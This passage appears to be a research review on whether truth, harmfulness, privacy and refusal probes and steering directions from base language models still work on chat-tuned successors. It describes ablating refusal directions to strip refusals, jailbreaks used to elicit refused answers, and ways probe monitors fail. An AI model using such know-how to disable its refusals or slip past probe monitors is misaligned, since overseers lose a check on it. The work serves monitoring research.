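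In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that many concepts that seemed to exist only in the chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B were artefacts. The standard crosscoder training objective penalises vector length, which can push the base model's vector to zero even when the base model uses the concept weakly. The base model may also represent the same concept through a different combination of dictionary entries. When they tested how well each supposedly chat-only vector explained the base model's activations, most of the 3,176 did not qualify as chat-specific. BatchTopK, a training method without the length penalty, largely removed both problems.

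The concepts that remained look like things developers would want a chat model to learn. Some respond to requests for harmful instructions, and others to stereotyping, false information from the user, personal questions about the model, or the answer length the user asked for. About 40% of the remaining concepts fire mainly on the tokens that mark turns in a conversation.

Minder and colleagues then fed base-model activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far its predictions moved from normal. This gap was more than three times as large over the first nine tokens they measured in each reply as over whole replies. Adding back the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked concepts closed 50% of the early gap, while adding back the less specific half closed 6%. So a fairly small set of concepts accounts for much of the difference in behaviour.

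The method can't distinguish a concept that post-training created from an old one that now responds to different inputs, so its results are consistent with feature drift. Either way, a probe fitted to the base model was fitted without examples of the concept as the chat model uses it.

### From a small average change to a working probe

The average similarity between a model's old and new activations can stay high even when a probe stops working. Suppose activations have 4,096 entries, each with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful prompts lie on average 2.5 units beyond harmless ones along a probe's direction. Fine-tuning moves the harmful prompts back by 2.5 units along that direction and leaves all other activations, including those on web text, unchanged. A typical activation is about 64 units long, so the cosine between a harmful prompt's old and new activations is about 0.9992, but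 the probe's AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.5.

In real activations, the few high-variance directions that distort the raw cosine also account for most of the variance, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance while reconstructing a probe's direction badly. Overall measures can also overstate how much a probe is affected. In Shire and Kim's Alpaca fine-tune, activations moved a long way but hardly at all along the probe's weights.

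The size of a change is also a poor guide to how much it matters for the model's own behaviour. Li and colleagues used gradients and corrupted inputs to estimate how much each connection between a model's components contributes to the right answer. The layers that contributed most were often not the ones whose attention patterns changed most. The researchers also tested fine-tuned models on a task unlike the one used for fine-tuning. Performance usually fell, and it tended to fall further when the two tasks relied on more of the same components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning reduced the drop.

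A probe is probably most at risk when post-training targets the concept it detects. Training on refusals could disturb a harmfulness probe while leaving a probe for the language of a text almost untouched, even though both use the same layer, with the same average change in activations. Measuring the change along the probe's weight vector, on prompts like those it will be used on, would be a better guide to this risk than a similarity score on web text.

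## Do truth and harmfulness probes from a base model work on its successors?

A frozen probe usually ranks or classifies inputs about as well on the successor as on the base model. Direct tests cover factual truth, harmful requests and some of the answers that chat models refuse to give, in models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. A probe for privacy violations did worse. It is less certain what the successful probes detect, because some harmfulness probes respond largely to alarming wording, which is the same in the input to both models.

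### Truth

Du and colleagues, who found through causal tracing that post-training hardly changes where a model stores facts, also transferred truth probes between versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They ran short statements such as "The otter is a mammal" through each version, took the last token's activations at layer 12, and computed the difference between the means for true and false statements. They tested each probe on one of six sets of statements after computing its direction from the other five. For example, the probe tested on statements about cities was computed from statements about Spanish words, inventors, animals, chemical symbols and general science.

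| Statements about | Base probe on base model | Instruct model's own probe | Base probe on instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Meanings of Spanish words | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors' home countries | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animals | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Scientific facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

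On the instruct model, the base probe was between 2.3 points less accurate and 3.8 points more accurate than the model's own probe. The range was −0.4 to +2.2 points on a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and −0.2 to +4.7 on Mistral-7B's instruct version. The base probe can do better because both probes are estimated from other kinds of statement, and either may happen to suit the sixth set better.

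For statements about cities, the base probe did far better on the instruct model's activations than on the base model's. Post-training seems to have made true and false statements on that topic easier to tell apart. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar result for OLMo-3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Truth probes refit on the post-trained models made fewer errors than those trained on the base models, regardless of the number of labelled examples.

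The base direction also worked for steering. Du and colleagues added it to or subtracted it from the activations at layers 8 to 12, and measured the change in the gap between the model's probabilities of answering "TRUE" and "FALSE". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model gives the wrong answer with certainty. In the instruct model, the base direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 across the six sets, and the model's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88. The base direction scored slightly higher on five sets, but it may just have been the longer vector, since Du and colleagues used each one at its original length. In Mistral-7B, the two directions scored within 0.02 of each other on every set.

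This is good evidence that the direction survives post-training, but it does not establish the operating point, because Du and colleagues measured only the probes' accuracy.

Post-training may also change which falsehoods a truth direction covers. In their work on the truthfulness spectrum, Ying and colleagues compared factual falsehood with sycophantic lying, where a model affirms something false to agree with the user. Probes trained on one kind transferred to the other substantially better in base models than in chat models, and the two directions were also more similar in base models. Ying and colleagues fitted probes to each model separately, so they did not test a base model's probes on its chat version. Still, a base-model truth probe that catches some sycophantic lies might miss them in the chat version while scoring just as well on facts about cities.

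*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scores each attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) in a base model for truthfulness, then applies the scores to instruction-tuned descendants and to descendants that also take images as input. It finds that descendants inherit the truthful heads, which fits with Du and colleagues' findings. This is weaker evidence for reusing a probe, because a head can keep its role while the direction it writes rotates.

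### Harmful requests

Tsatsos ran the most thorough test of whether a harmfulness probe trained on a base model works on its successors. Each of the four base models had two successors, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by distillation and a chat model that the base model's developer instruction-tuned. Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model and applied it unchanged to both successors, keeping the base model's standardisation. All the models received the prompts as raw text, without chat formatting, so a base model and its successors processed identical tokens.

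To stop probes from succeeding by memorising vocabulary, Tsatsos merged XSTest's prompts into eight groups, each containing safe and unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos trained each probe on seven groups, chose its layer using only those seven, and tested it on the eighth. Tsatsos repeated this with each group held out in turn, and the table shows each model's average over the eight results.

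| Base model (probe's AUC on it) | Successor | Rotation | Frozen probe's AUC | Refit probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
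| | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Moving the probe to a successor changed its AUC by −0.011 to +0.027. Tsatsos calls the accuracy similar but does not claim to have proved it equal. For the distilled models, the 95% intervals include AUC losses of up to 0.006 to 0.045, depending on the family, and those intervals are too narrow because any two of the eight training sets share six groups. The averages also hide some larger drops. When Tsatsos fixed one layer per family, the Llama probe's AUC on the historical events group fell by 0.125 after distillation, though that group has only 50 prompts.

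A second test used prompts from other benchmarks, including 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones from OR-Bench. Probes trained on all of XSTest separated these two kinds with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.84 on the base models. Applying the same probes to the successors changed the AUC by −0.015 to +0.053, and it rose on all four instruction-tuned models. New prompts lowered AUC much more than new models did. On the base Llama model, AUC was 0.908 on XSTest and 0.669 on OR-Bench.

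A frozen probe that matches its old AUC can still do worse than one refit on the successor, because the successors separate the classes better than the base models did. On XSTest, the refit probe's AUC was higher in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. On OR-Bench, it was about 0.06 higher for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, but about 0.03 lower for the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

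When two probes both have AUCs near 1, a small gap in AUC understates the difference in how well they separate the classes. On Qwen2.5-14B's instruction-tuned version, the frozen probe scored 0.926 and the refit probe 0.951. Solving AUC = Φ(d′/√2) for d′ gives class separations of about 2.05 and 2.34, so the frozen probe achieved about 87% of the refit probe's separation.

The rotation in the table is the angle between the base model's and the successor's safety directions, each running from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. It poorly predicted the change in AUC. In the four distilled models, the direction rotated by 30° to 35°, and the probe's AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010. In the two instruction-tuned models where the direction rotated by only 17°, AUC changed by +0.006 and +0.027. The cosine rule, under which a frozen probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation, does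 not give a reliable lower limit either. Probes on the distilled models kept more than cos θ, but those on the instruction-tuned models kept 0.88 to 0.99 of the separation, which is more than cos θ in two families and less in the other two.

To judge whether 30° is a large rotation, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from every way of splitting the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three marked whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. Under distillation, the safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group-split directions in three of the families, and less than all of them in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The margins were only about 0.01 in cosine. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in every family. Distillation therefore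 seems to rotate most directions by about this much, with no special effect on harmfulness. These models were trained on a large body of reasoning text, so this may not hold for fine-tuning aimed at safety.

Tsatsos lists several limits. The labels record what a well-calibrated model should refuse, and no experiment checked what these models actually refuse. The chat models ran without their usual chat format. All four base models come from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, the distilled models share one recipe, and the 32-billion-parameter models ran in 4-bit precision. The study includes no successors trained by reinforcement learning alone.

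Other work extends the result to more model families. Shire and Kim found that the AUC of their own harmfulness probes barely changed across public updates. They also describe an anonymous October 2026 study that transferred probes among the base and post-training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. Rankings held in that study too, although the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold drifted.

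### Answers that a chat model refuses to give

A base model will often answer a question that its chat version refuses, such as what a country's average IQ is. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) tests whether a probe trained on the base model can recover the answer that the chat model refuses to give. The experiments use Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Yi-6B. The models' answers are often prejudiced or meaningless, and Shrivastava and Holtzman treat them only as facts about the models.

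Their probes predict a number instead of a class. The researchers gave the base model a neutral sentence, "This document describes" followed by the name of a country, occupation, political figure or invented person. They recorded the last token's activation at each layer and fitted a linear regression from it to the number the base model gave when asked directly. Then they applied the regression to the chat model's activations for the same sentence and compared its predictions with the chat model's answers. They got those answers with two jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past refusals. One showed the model five example questions with answers, and the other asked it to play an unfiltered character.

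For many attributes, the base model's probe predicted the chat model's answers about as well as a probe trained on the chat model. The results were best for countries. For political figures and invented names, the base model's probe often did significantly worse, but in many of those cases the chat model's probe was poor too. Transfer was more reliable for answers from the five-example jailbreak than for those from the role-play.

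The failures are hard to interpret because the experiment needs the chat model to represent the attribute along the old direction and to give roughly the same answers as the base model. If post-training changed a model's estimates for political figures, a probe fitted to the old estimates would do badly even if the direction were intact. Jailbroken answers also vary with the prompt that produces them, which limits how well any probe can predict them.

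Shrivastava and Holtzman measured success by the correlation between predictions and answers, which does not change if every prediction is too high by the same amount or twice as far from the average as it should be. Like AUC, correlation can show that the probe still orders the entities correctly, but not that its predicted values are accurate. An auditor could use such a probe to find which countries a chat model internally ranks low, but would need to check the predicted numbers.

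### A privacy probe that did worse

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, studied probes that detect attempts to extract private information from an AI agent. In one scenario, the agent holds a patient's records and talks to an insurance representative. The agent may disclose the patient's age and policy details but not, for example, unrelated medical history. The probe is a logistic regression on the activations for the incoming message and should flag requests for information the representative has no right to.

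Das and Fioretto trained truth and harmfulness probes on Qwen2.5-7B and tested them on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Accuracy fell at most layers but stayed high at several later ones. They report similar results from Qwen2.5-7B to the instruction-tuned Coder model, and from the 14-billion-parameter base model to its instruct version. They advise retraining the probes after any fine-tuning, since they take little compute to train.

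Das and Fioretto's result conflicts less with Tsatsos's than it seems to. They measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, not AUC, so a shift in scores may explain part of the loss. They interpret the loss as a change in the privacy direction, and the noisier gap between the two classes' scores on the instruct model gives that some support. Without an AUC, it is hard to say how much accuracy a new threshold would have recovered. On the same step, from Qwen2.5-7B to its instruct version, Shire and Kim's harmfulness probe kept its false-positive rate within a factor of two of the original.

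Transfer may also depend on the concept. Whether a request violates privacy in these scenarios depends on instructions about what the agent may share with whom, and instruction tuning is meant to change how a model handles instructions. A harmful request is usually harmful regardless of who asks. Within a single model, GPT-OSS 20B, Das and Fioretto found that a general harmfulness probe never exceeded 65% accuracy on the privacy messages, so the two kinds of probe detect different things.

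The design of the dataset could also have made the probe fragile. The insurance scenario had 40 malicious and 40 harmless prompts, each combined with 200 patient profiles to make 16,000 inputs. The same prompt could appear in both the training and test data, though never with the same profile. A probe could therefore reach high accuracy partly by recognising individual prompts, and features that identify 80 particular texts may survive fine-tuning less well than a general concept.

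The layers where probes still worked after the update in *NeuroFilter* would be hard to identify in advance. Das and Fioretto tested the same kind of probe in three larger models, and it scored close to 100% at nearly every layer on the model it came from. If the 7-billion-parameter base model behaves the same way, validating probes on it would do little to show which layers will still work after the update.

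### Harm or alarming wording?

A frozen probe can carry over well even if the model's concept of harm has changed. If the probe mostly detects words such as "bomb" or a typical way of asking for dangerous instructions, it will work on any successor that represents these in the same way.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, give strong evidence that many harmfulness probes work this way. They trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using one set of malicious questions and one set of ordinary instructions. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets, but they caught between 0% and 30.5% of the malicious prompts in a different set, HarmBench.

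A naive Bayes classifier, which combines the frequencies of words and short phrases, did nearly as well as the probes on the original sets, with accuracies of 84% to 100%. Wang and colleagues then rewrote the malicious prompts to make them harmless while keeping their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still labeled 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts malicious. When the researchers paraphrased these harmless prompts, the classifiers correctly labeled 83% to 100% of them harmless. The classifiers had evidently learned the form of a typical malicious question. They also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

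Wang and colleagues didn't move probes between model versions, but their results affect how to interpret a successful transfer. A probe that reads wording is acceptable if the goal is only for the old monitor to perform as before, weaknesses included, but its transfer is weak evidence that fine-tuning preserved the model's concept of harm.

Tsatsos's text-only baseline helps to separate the two cases. This logistic regression on short sequences of characters, trained on the same XSTest prompts as the probe, reached an AUC of 0.728. Classifiers that used whole words scored 0.68, and prompt length alone scored 0.51. The base models' probes beat the baseline by 0.15 to 0.20 on average, and did so in all eight groups in every family.

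The baseline uses only the text, not a model, so its score is the same for a base model and its successors. Comparing the probes with it therefore shows whether the part of their performance that goes beyond the text carried over. On XSTest it did, since the frozen probes beat the baseline by 0.14 to 0.21 on the successors. On OR-Bench the baseline scored 0.640, and the probes beat it by 0.03 to 0.20 on the base models and by 0.05 to 0.21 on the successors. The 0.03 margin, on the Llama-3.1-8B base model, is within sampling error.

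On XSTest, the probes detect something that character counts miss and that survives distillation and instruction tuning. It could be a threatening tone or a sensitive topic rather than harm. Short sequences of characters capture these badly, so a text classifier that understands sentences might close more of the gap with the probes. The OR-Bench results also suggest that the probes respond to more than harm. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos also translated the safety direction into words from the model's vocabulary. In the two larger Qwen families, the top words included "anonymous" and "dispose", which are typical of the unsafe prompts, and no words of refusal. Tsatsos gives this little weight because the method is indirect and produced only fragments in the other two families.

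Wording is less of a problem in the other experiments. Shrivastava and Holtzman use a neutral sentence that doesn't mention the attribute the probe predicts, though a probe for one attribute of a country could still rely on a related one, such as wealth. Du and colleagues' true and false statements often differ only in a name.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that earlier truth probes failed on negated statements, a sign that the probes may have detected something that only correlated with truth in their training data. Du and colleagues used negated statements in their causal tracing but not in their probe-transfer tests, so those tests can't show whether the base model's probe handles negation or whether post-training changes that.

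## Does a refusal direction carry over between a base model and its chat version?

In the models tested so far, a chat model's refusal direction usually controls refusal in the base model too, but a base model's direction often has little effect in the chat model. By contrast, a base model's truth direction steered the chat model about as well as the chat model's own. Most of the refusal experiments used models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Most also counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", which misses refusals worded differently.

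### From the chat model to the base model

Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction in each of their 13 chat models by computing a difference in means at every layer and at each template token after the user's instruction. They kept the vector that best controlled refusal on a small validation set while changing other behaviour little. They therefore chose it for its effect on the model, not for how well it separated harmful requests from harmless ones. They note that the vector may represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

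To find out whether safety training creates this direction, they compared four chat models with their base versions. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through each model and measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the chat model's direction. In the base models, as in the chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that the representation already exists after pretraining and that safety training repurposes it. In effect, they used the chat model's direction as a probe on the base model. They didn't steer with the direction or ablate it in the base models, which they assumed do not refuse harmful requests.

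Base models can refuse harmful requests before any chat fine-tuning. Kissane and colleagues put 100 harmful requests, in a dialogue format, to the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average these models refused 48% of the requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. A base model continues text plausibly, and a plausible assistant often declines such requests. Leaked ChatGPT transcripts in the pretraining data may explain some of these refusals, but LLaMA 1's training data predates ChatGPT and the model still refused about half.

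Kissane and colleagues then computed a refusal direction in each base model and in its chat version, using 32 pairs of instructions. Adding either direction to the base models raised their refusals of harmful requests above 88%, but also made them refuse harmless requests. In the Qwen and Gemma base models, ablating the direction removed nearly all refusals, so these models already used roughly the same direction as their chat versions.

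Both families may be favourable cases for transfer, because their base models are not pure predictors of web text. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Alibaba mixed instruction data into the pretraining of Qwen2, the release after Qwen 1.5, and may have done the same for Qwen 1.5. The Qwen base model also handled the chat model's template without trouble.

In LLaMA 1, adding a refusal direction still made the base model refuse more, but ablating one didn't stop its refusals. The base model's own direction also tended to produce what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent refusals", in which the model replies that it doesn't understand the request or can't do the task. Its chat version, Vicuna 7B, refuses with long moral explanations instead.

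Refusals in a base model and in its chat version may be different behaviours that happen to use similar phrases. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and found that they pointed different ways but shared a large common component. Ablating a direction built from a mixture of all 11 suppressed refusal across categories. If a base model mostly refuses by saying it doesn't know, and its chat version mostly objects on principle, a direction from one might cover only part of the other's refusals.

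### From the base model to the chat model

Du and colleagues extended these experiments by testing the opposite transfer, from base model to chat model. They computed a refusal direction in each base model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then tested both that direction and the chat model's own direction in the chat model. They ablated each direction for 100 harmful requests and added it for 100 harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of each set that the chat models refused.

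| Chat model | Harmful: no change | Harmful: own direction ablated | Harmful: base direction ablated | Harmless: no change | Harmless: own direction added | Harmless: base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |

In Llama, the chat model's own direction controlled refusal almost completely. The base model's direction had almost no effect, as refusals fell only from 98% to 95% on 100 prompts, which is within sampling error. Gemma's results were similar. Qwen is an exception that Du and colleagues play down by calling the transfer "not very successful". Ablating the base direction cut Qwen's refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, compared with 4% for the chat model's own direction. This may be because Qwen's base model already resembled a chat model.

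The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because Kissane and colleagues mostly moved directions from the chat model to the base model, while Du and colleagues moved them from base to chat. Kissane and colleagues also report one test from base to chat, which agrees with Du and colleagues' results. Ablating Vicuna's own direction stopped it from refusing, but ablating the direction from its base model, LLaMA 1, did not.

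The Llama result is weaker evidence of a change during post-training than it seems, because the base direction hardly worked in the base model either. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests to begin with, and ablating its own direction lowered this to 17%. Du and colleagues may not have found a direction that controls the base model's refusals, which would leave little to transfer. The direction did have some effect, since adding it made the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests.

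Gemma 2 9B is a better test because its base model has a working refusal direction, which Kissane and colleagues ablated to nearly eliminate that model's refusals. But the direction that Du and colleagues computed from the base model reduced the chat model's refusals only from 98% to 87%. The two teams may not have found the same vector, since Kissane's team used 32 pairs of instructions and Du's used 128 instructions of each kind.

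Du and colleagues also tested Tulu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with only supervised fine-tuning. It comes from a separate project and is not an intermediate stage of Meta's instruct model. Ablating Tulu 3's refusal direction in Meta's model cut refusals from 98% to 36%. This shows how well a direction transfers between two fine-tunes of the same base model, not whether it develops gradually over post-training.

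Forward transfer has worked for refusal in one other setting. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery and colleagues built vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. When they added vectors from the Llama 2 7B base model to the chat model's activations, the effect carried over strongly, especially between layers 10 and 15. The base and chat vectors were also relatively similar in about the same layers.

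This result covers something narrower than refusing a request, because the refusal vector changed which multiple-choice answer a chat model preferred but barely affected the text it wrote. In the 13-billion-parameter chat model, adding its own refusal vector raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. In the 7-billion-parameter model's written answers, the refusal score stayed between 4.60 and 4.62 whether Panickssery and colleagues added the vector, subtracted it or left the model alone. Their transfer test also only added vectors, which is easier to get right than ablating them.

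### Why the two transfers differ

In Llama-3.1-8B, Du and colleagues found a very low cosine between the base model's refusal direction and the directions of both fine-tuned versions. A low cosine weakens ablation much more than addition. Suppose that the chat model's refusal depends on the component of an activation along a unit vector ĉ, and that the unit vector b̂ from the base model has cosine γ with ĉ. Take an activation that lies along ĉ with length one. After ablation of b̂, its component along ĉ is

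ĉ·(ĉ − (b̂·ĉ)b̂) = 1 − γ²

If the base model's refusal direction b̂ and the chat model's direction ĉ have a cosine γ of 0.3, ablating b̂ leaves 91% of the refusal signal along ĉ. Even at 0.7, about half remains. Adding a vector of length L along b̂ moves the activation by γL along ĉ, so a long enough vector can cause refusals even when γ is small. Results from Tulu 3 fit this. Adding the Llama base direction made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but ablating that direction left its refusals of harmful requests at 99%.

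The formula can't explain why transfer works better in one direction than the other, because the cosine between two vectors is the same whichever one is moved. A likely reason is that the two vectors contain different information. Harmful and harmless instructions differ in topic, tone and whether the model is about to refuse. A chat model refuses nearly all the harmful ones, so the difference between its two averages includes a large refusal component. A base model refuses fewer and does so less consistently, so its difference mostly reflects topic.

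A toy example shows that this alone can produce the pattern. Each activation is a pair of numbers, the first for a harmful topic and the second for refusal. In both models, a higher second number makes refusal more likely, and harmless prompts are at (0, 0). Harmful prompts are at (4, 0.5) in the base model and (1, 4) in the chat model, so these pairs are also the models' difference-in-means directions, and the cosine between them is 0.36. The table shows the second number after each intervention.

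| Intervention | Base direction (4, 0.5) | Chat direction (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Add to a harmless prompt in either model | 0.5 | 4 |
| Ablate from a harmful prompt in the base model (0.5 before) | 0 | −0.9 |
| Ablate from a harmful prompt in the chat model (4 before) | 3.8 | 0 |

The chat direction controls refusal in both models, but the base direction controls it only in the base model, where there was little refusal to remove. Both directions still score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones in both models, so they work as probes. This matches what Arditi and colleagues saw when they projected base-model activations onto the chat model's direction. Real models are more complicated because refusal doesn't depend on a single number. Post-training can also change the later layers, so the chat model may respond differently to the same vector.

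Galichin and colleagues provide more direct evidence that harmful prompts activate different features in the two versions. They used a sparse autoencoder trained on the Gemma 2 2B base model, so all its features came from pretraining. They ranked the features by how much more strongly they activated on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only 5 features ranked in the top 64 for both models.

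They then tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction as the best-fitting weighted sum of the features on each list. The vector built from the chat model's 64 features had a cosine of 0.51 with the real direction, and the one built from the base model's 64 features had a cosine of 0.34. The difference was much larger when they intervened on the chat model. Ablating the chat-feature vector cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from about 100% to about 10%, as low as with the real direction, while ablating the base-feature vector cut it only to about 70%. Adding the chat-feature vector to harmless prompts caused refusals about 50% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the base-feature vector.

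This result shows more than a low cosine between two difference-in-means vectors would. Even with weights fitted to the chat model's real direction, the base model's list of features lacked most of what controls refusal. The features that control it existed in the base model but ranked lower there on harmful prompts. Chat training seems to have connected existing features to harmful requests instead of strengthening the ones that already responded. The test covers one layer of one small model, and even the better reconstruction matched the real direction only loosely.

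The same reasoning may explain why Panickssery and colleagues succeeded with base-model vectors. Their multiple-choice data included the refusal as one of the answers, so the base model only had to represent a refusal it was reading. Its vector could therefore contain a strong refusal component even if the model would rarely refuse on its own. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. One test would be to compute a base model's direction from harmful requests it refuses and harmful requests it answers, which would keep the topic roughly constant.

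### Moral framing

Information about moral framing, like information about refusal, can be present before post-training but affect behaviour mainly afterwards. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz studied this in Gemma 3 4B in *Decoded but Unused* (2026). They wrote 100 dilemmas based on events in *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. Each had a version sympathetic to the person who acted, a condemning version and an abstract one. They asked the model whether the actions were justified and measured its score for "Yes" minus its score for "No".

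| Measurement | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for sympathetic or condemning framing | 92% | 97% |
| Change in the score gap from condemning to sympathetic framing | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Cosine between framing and judgement directions at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The framing direction is the difference between the average activations for sympathetic and condemning versions. The judgement direction is the difference between the output weights for "Yes" and "No". Moving along the judgement direction makes one answer more likely relative to the other, so the larger cosine between the two directions after instruction tuning means that tuning brought the framing information closer to what decides the answer. Konrad and colleagues computed each cosine inside a single model, which avoids comparing coordinates across versions.

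Interventions in the tuned model support this account. Replacing the output of ten attention heads in layers 23 to 25 with its average reduced the effect of framing by 59%, while doing the same to ten randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. The paper reports no such interventions in the base model, so the evidence that the base model doesn't use the framing is that its answers didn't change.

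Perhaps the answers stayed the same simply because the base model didn't treat the prompt as a question to answer, and so had no verdict for the framing to change. Putting example questions and answers before the dilemma might have produced a verdict, as it did in the experiments on truth. The probe may also detect style instead of moral content, since sympathetic versions are often written in the voice of the person who acted and condemning versions in the voice of a victim. The probes were refit for each model, so the result doesn't show how a frozen probe would perform.

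Other studies of moral content suggest that the boundary is less sharp. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of each attention head in base and instruction-tuned models on the same pairs of moral prompts. Instruction tuning mainly changed the total effect and left its distribution among heads much the same. The total fell by 48% in Llama-3.2-1B and 46% in Qwen2.5-3B, but rose by 13% and 20% in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Base models therefore use some moral information, at least on simpler inputs than a reframed story, and tuning can reduce its effect.

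*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* examined 13 open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that several ethical systems share a small set of directions that affect moral judgements. These directions could already be recovered from the base models. Supervised fine-tuning reshaped them, but later preference learning did not. Together with the study of attention heads, this makes it unlikely that moral representations generally go unused until post-training. The framing result in Gemma 3 4B may be an extreme case or may depend on the form of the question.

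### Reading a direction and controlling behaviour with it

The difference is clearest in Llama-3.1-8B, where researchers have tried both uses on the same base and instruct models. Tsatsos's frozen probe from the base model separated unsafe from safe prompts slightly better in the instruct model than in the base model. When Du and colleagues ablated the base model's direction in the instruct model, its refusal rate changed by three percentage points. The two vectors differ because the probe came from logistic regression on XSTest and the direction from a difference in means on other prompts. Both came from the base model's contrast between harmful and harmless requests.

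A harmfulness probe from a base model can therefore still detect harmful requests in the chat model without predicting whether the chat model will refuse them. This is acceptable for a company that wants to flag such requests regardless of how the model responds. But the probe's score would be a misleading measure of the strength of a model's safety training, because further fine-tuning could weaken the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests without changing the score.

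Failed steering is equally weak evidence that a representation has disappeared. In Galichin and colleagues' experiment, the features that control refusal were present in both the base and chat models, and only the set that responded to harmful prompts had changed. A researcher who steered with the base model's vector and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that chat training had created a new mechanism.

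To show that a direction controls a behaviour in a new version of a model, a researcher has to repeat the intervention there and compare the effect with that of ablating the new version's own direction. In Du and colleagues' experiments, Tulu 3 refused 99% of harmful requests both before and after the base model's direction was ablated. It still refused 79% when its own direction was ablated, so most of its refusals didn't depend on any single direction that the method could find. Without this comparison, the first result would look like a complete failure of transfer.

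## Does a direction found in one fine-tune work in other fine-tunes of the same parent?

A direction found in one fine-tune often works in others of the same parent, but a direction taken from the parent itself is usually a safer choice. Few studies have moved an unchanged vector between fine-tunes. Most compute a new direction in each model and measure the angles between them, which is only indirect evidence of how well the old vector would work. The tests cover refusal, reward hacking and broadly harmful advice, mostly in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

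### Why shared parentage helps

Two fine-tunes of one model start from identical weights, whereas two models trained from scratch shouldn't be expected to use the same coordinates. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) computed refusal directions for eight independently trained models, and the cosine between any two was at most 0.031 in absolute value. They also computed refusal directions for seven official instruct models and for popular derivatives published by others.

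| Change to the official model | Cosine with the official model's direction | Refusal signal left after ablating the official direction |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 0.97 to 0.99 | 1% to 7% |
| LoRA adapter | 0.80 to 0.96 | 8% to 37% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.68 to 0.93 | 13% to 54% |
| Merging with other models | 0.67 to 0.79 | 38% to 55% |

The last column uses the earlier formula, 1 − γ², and assumes that a derivative's refusals depend only on its own direction. Xu and Sheng measured only angles and didn't steer any model. If the formula holds, adding an official direction should still cause refusals in most derivatives, but ablating it could leave half the refusal signal in some of them.

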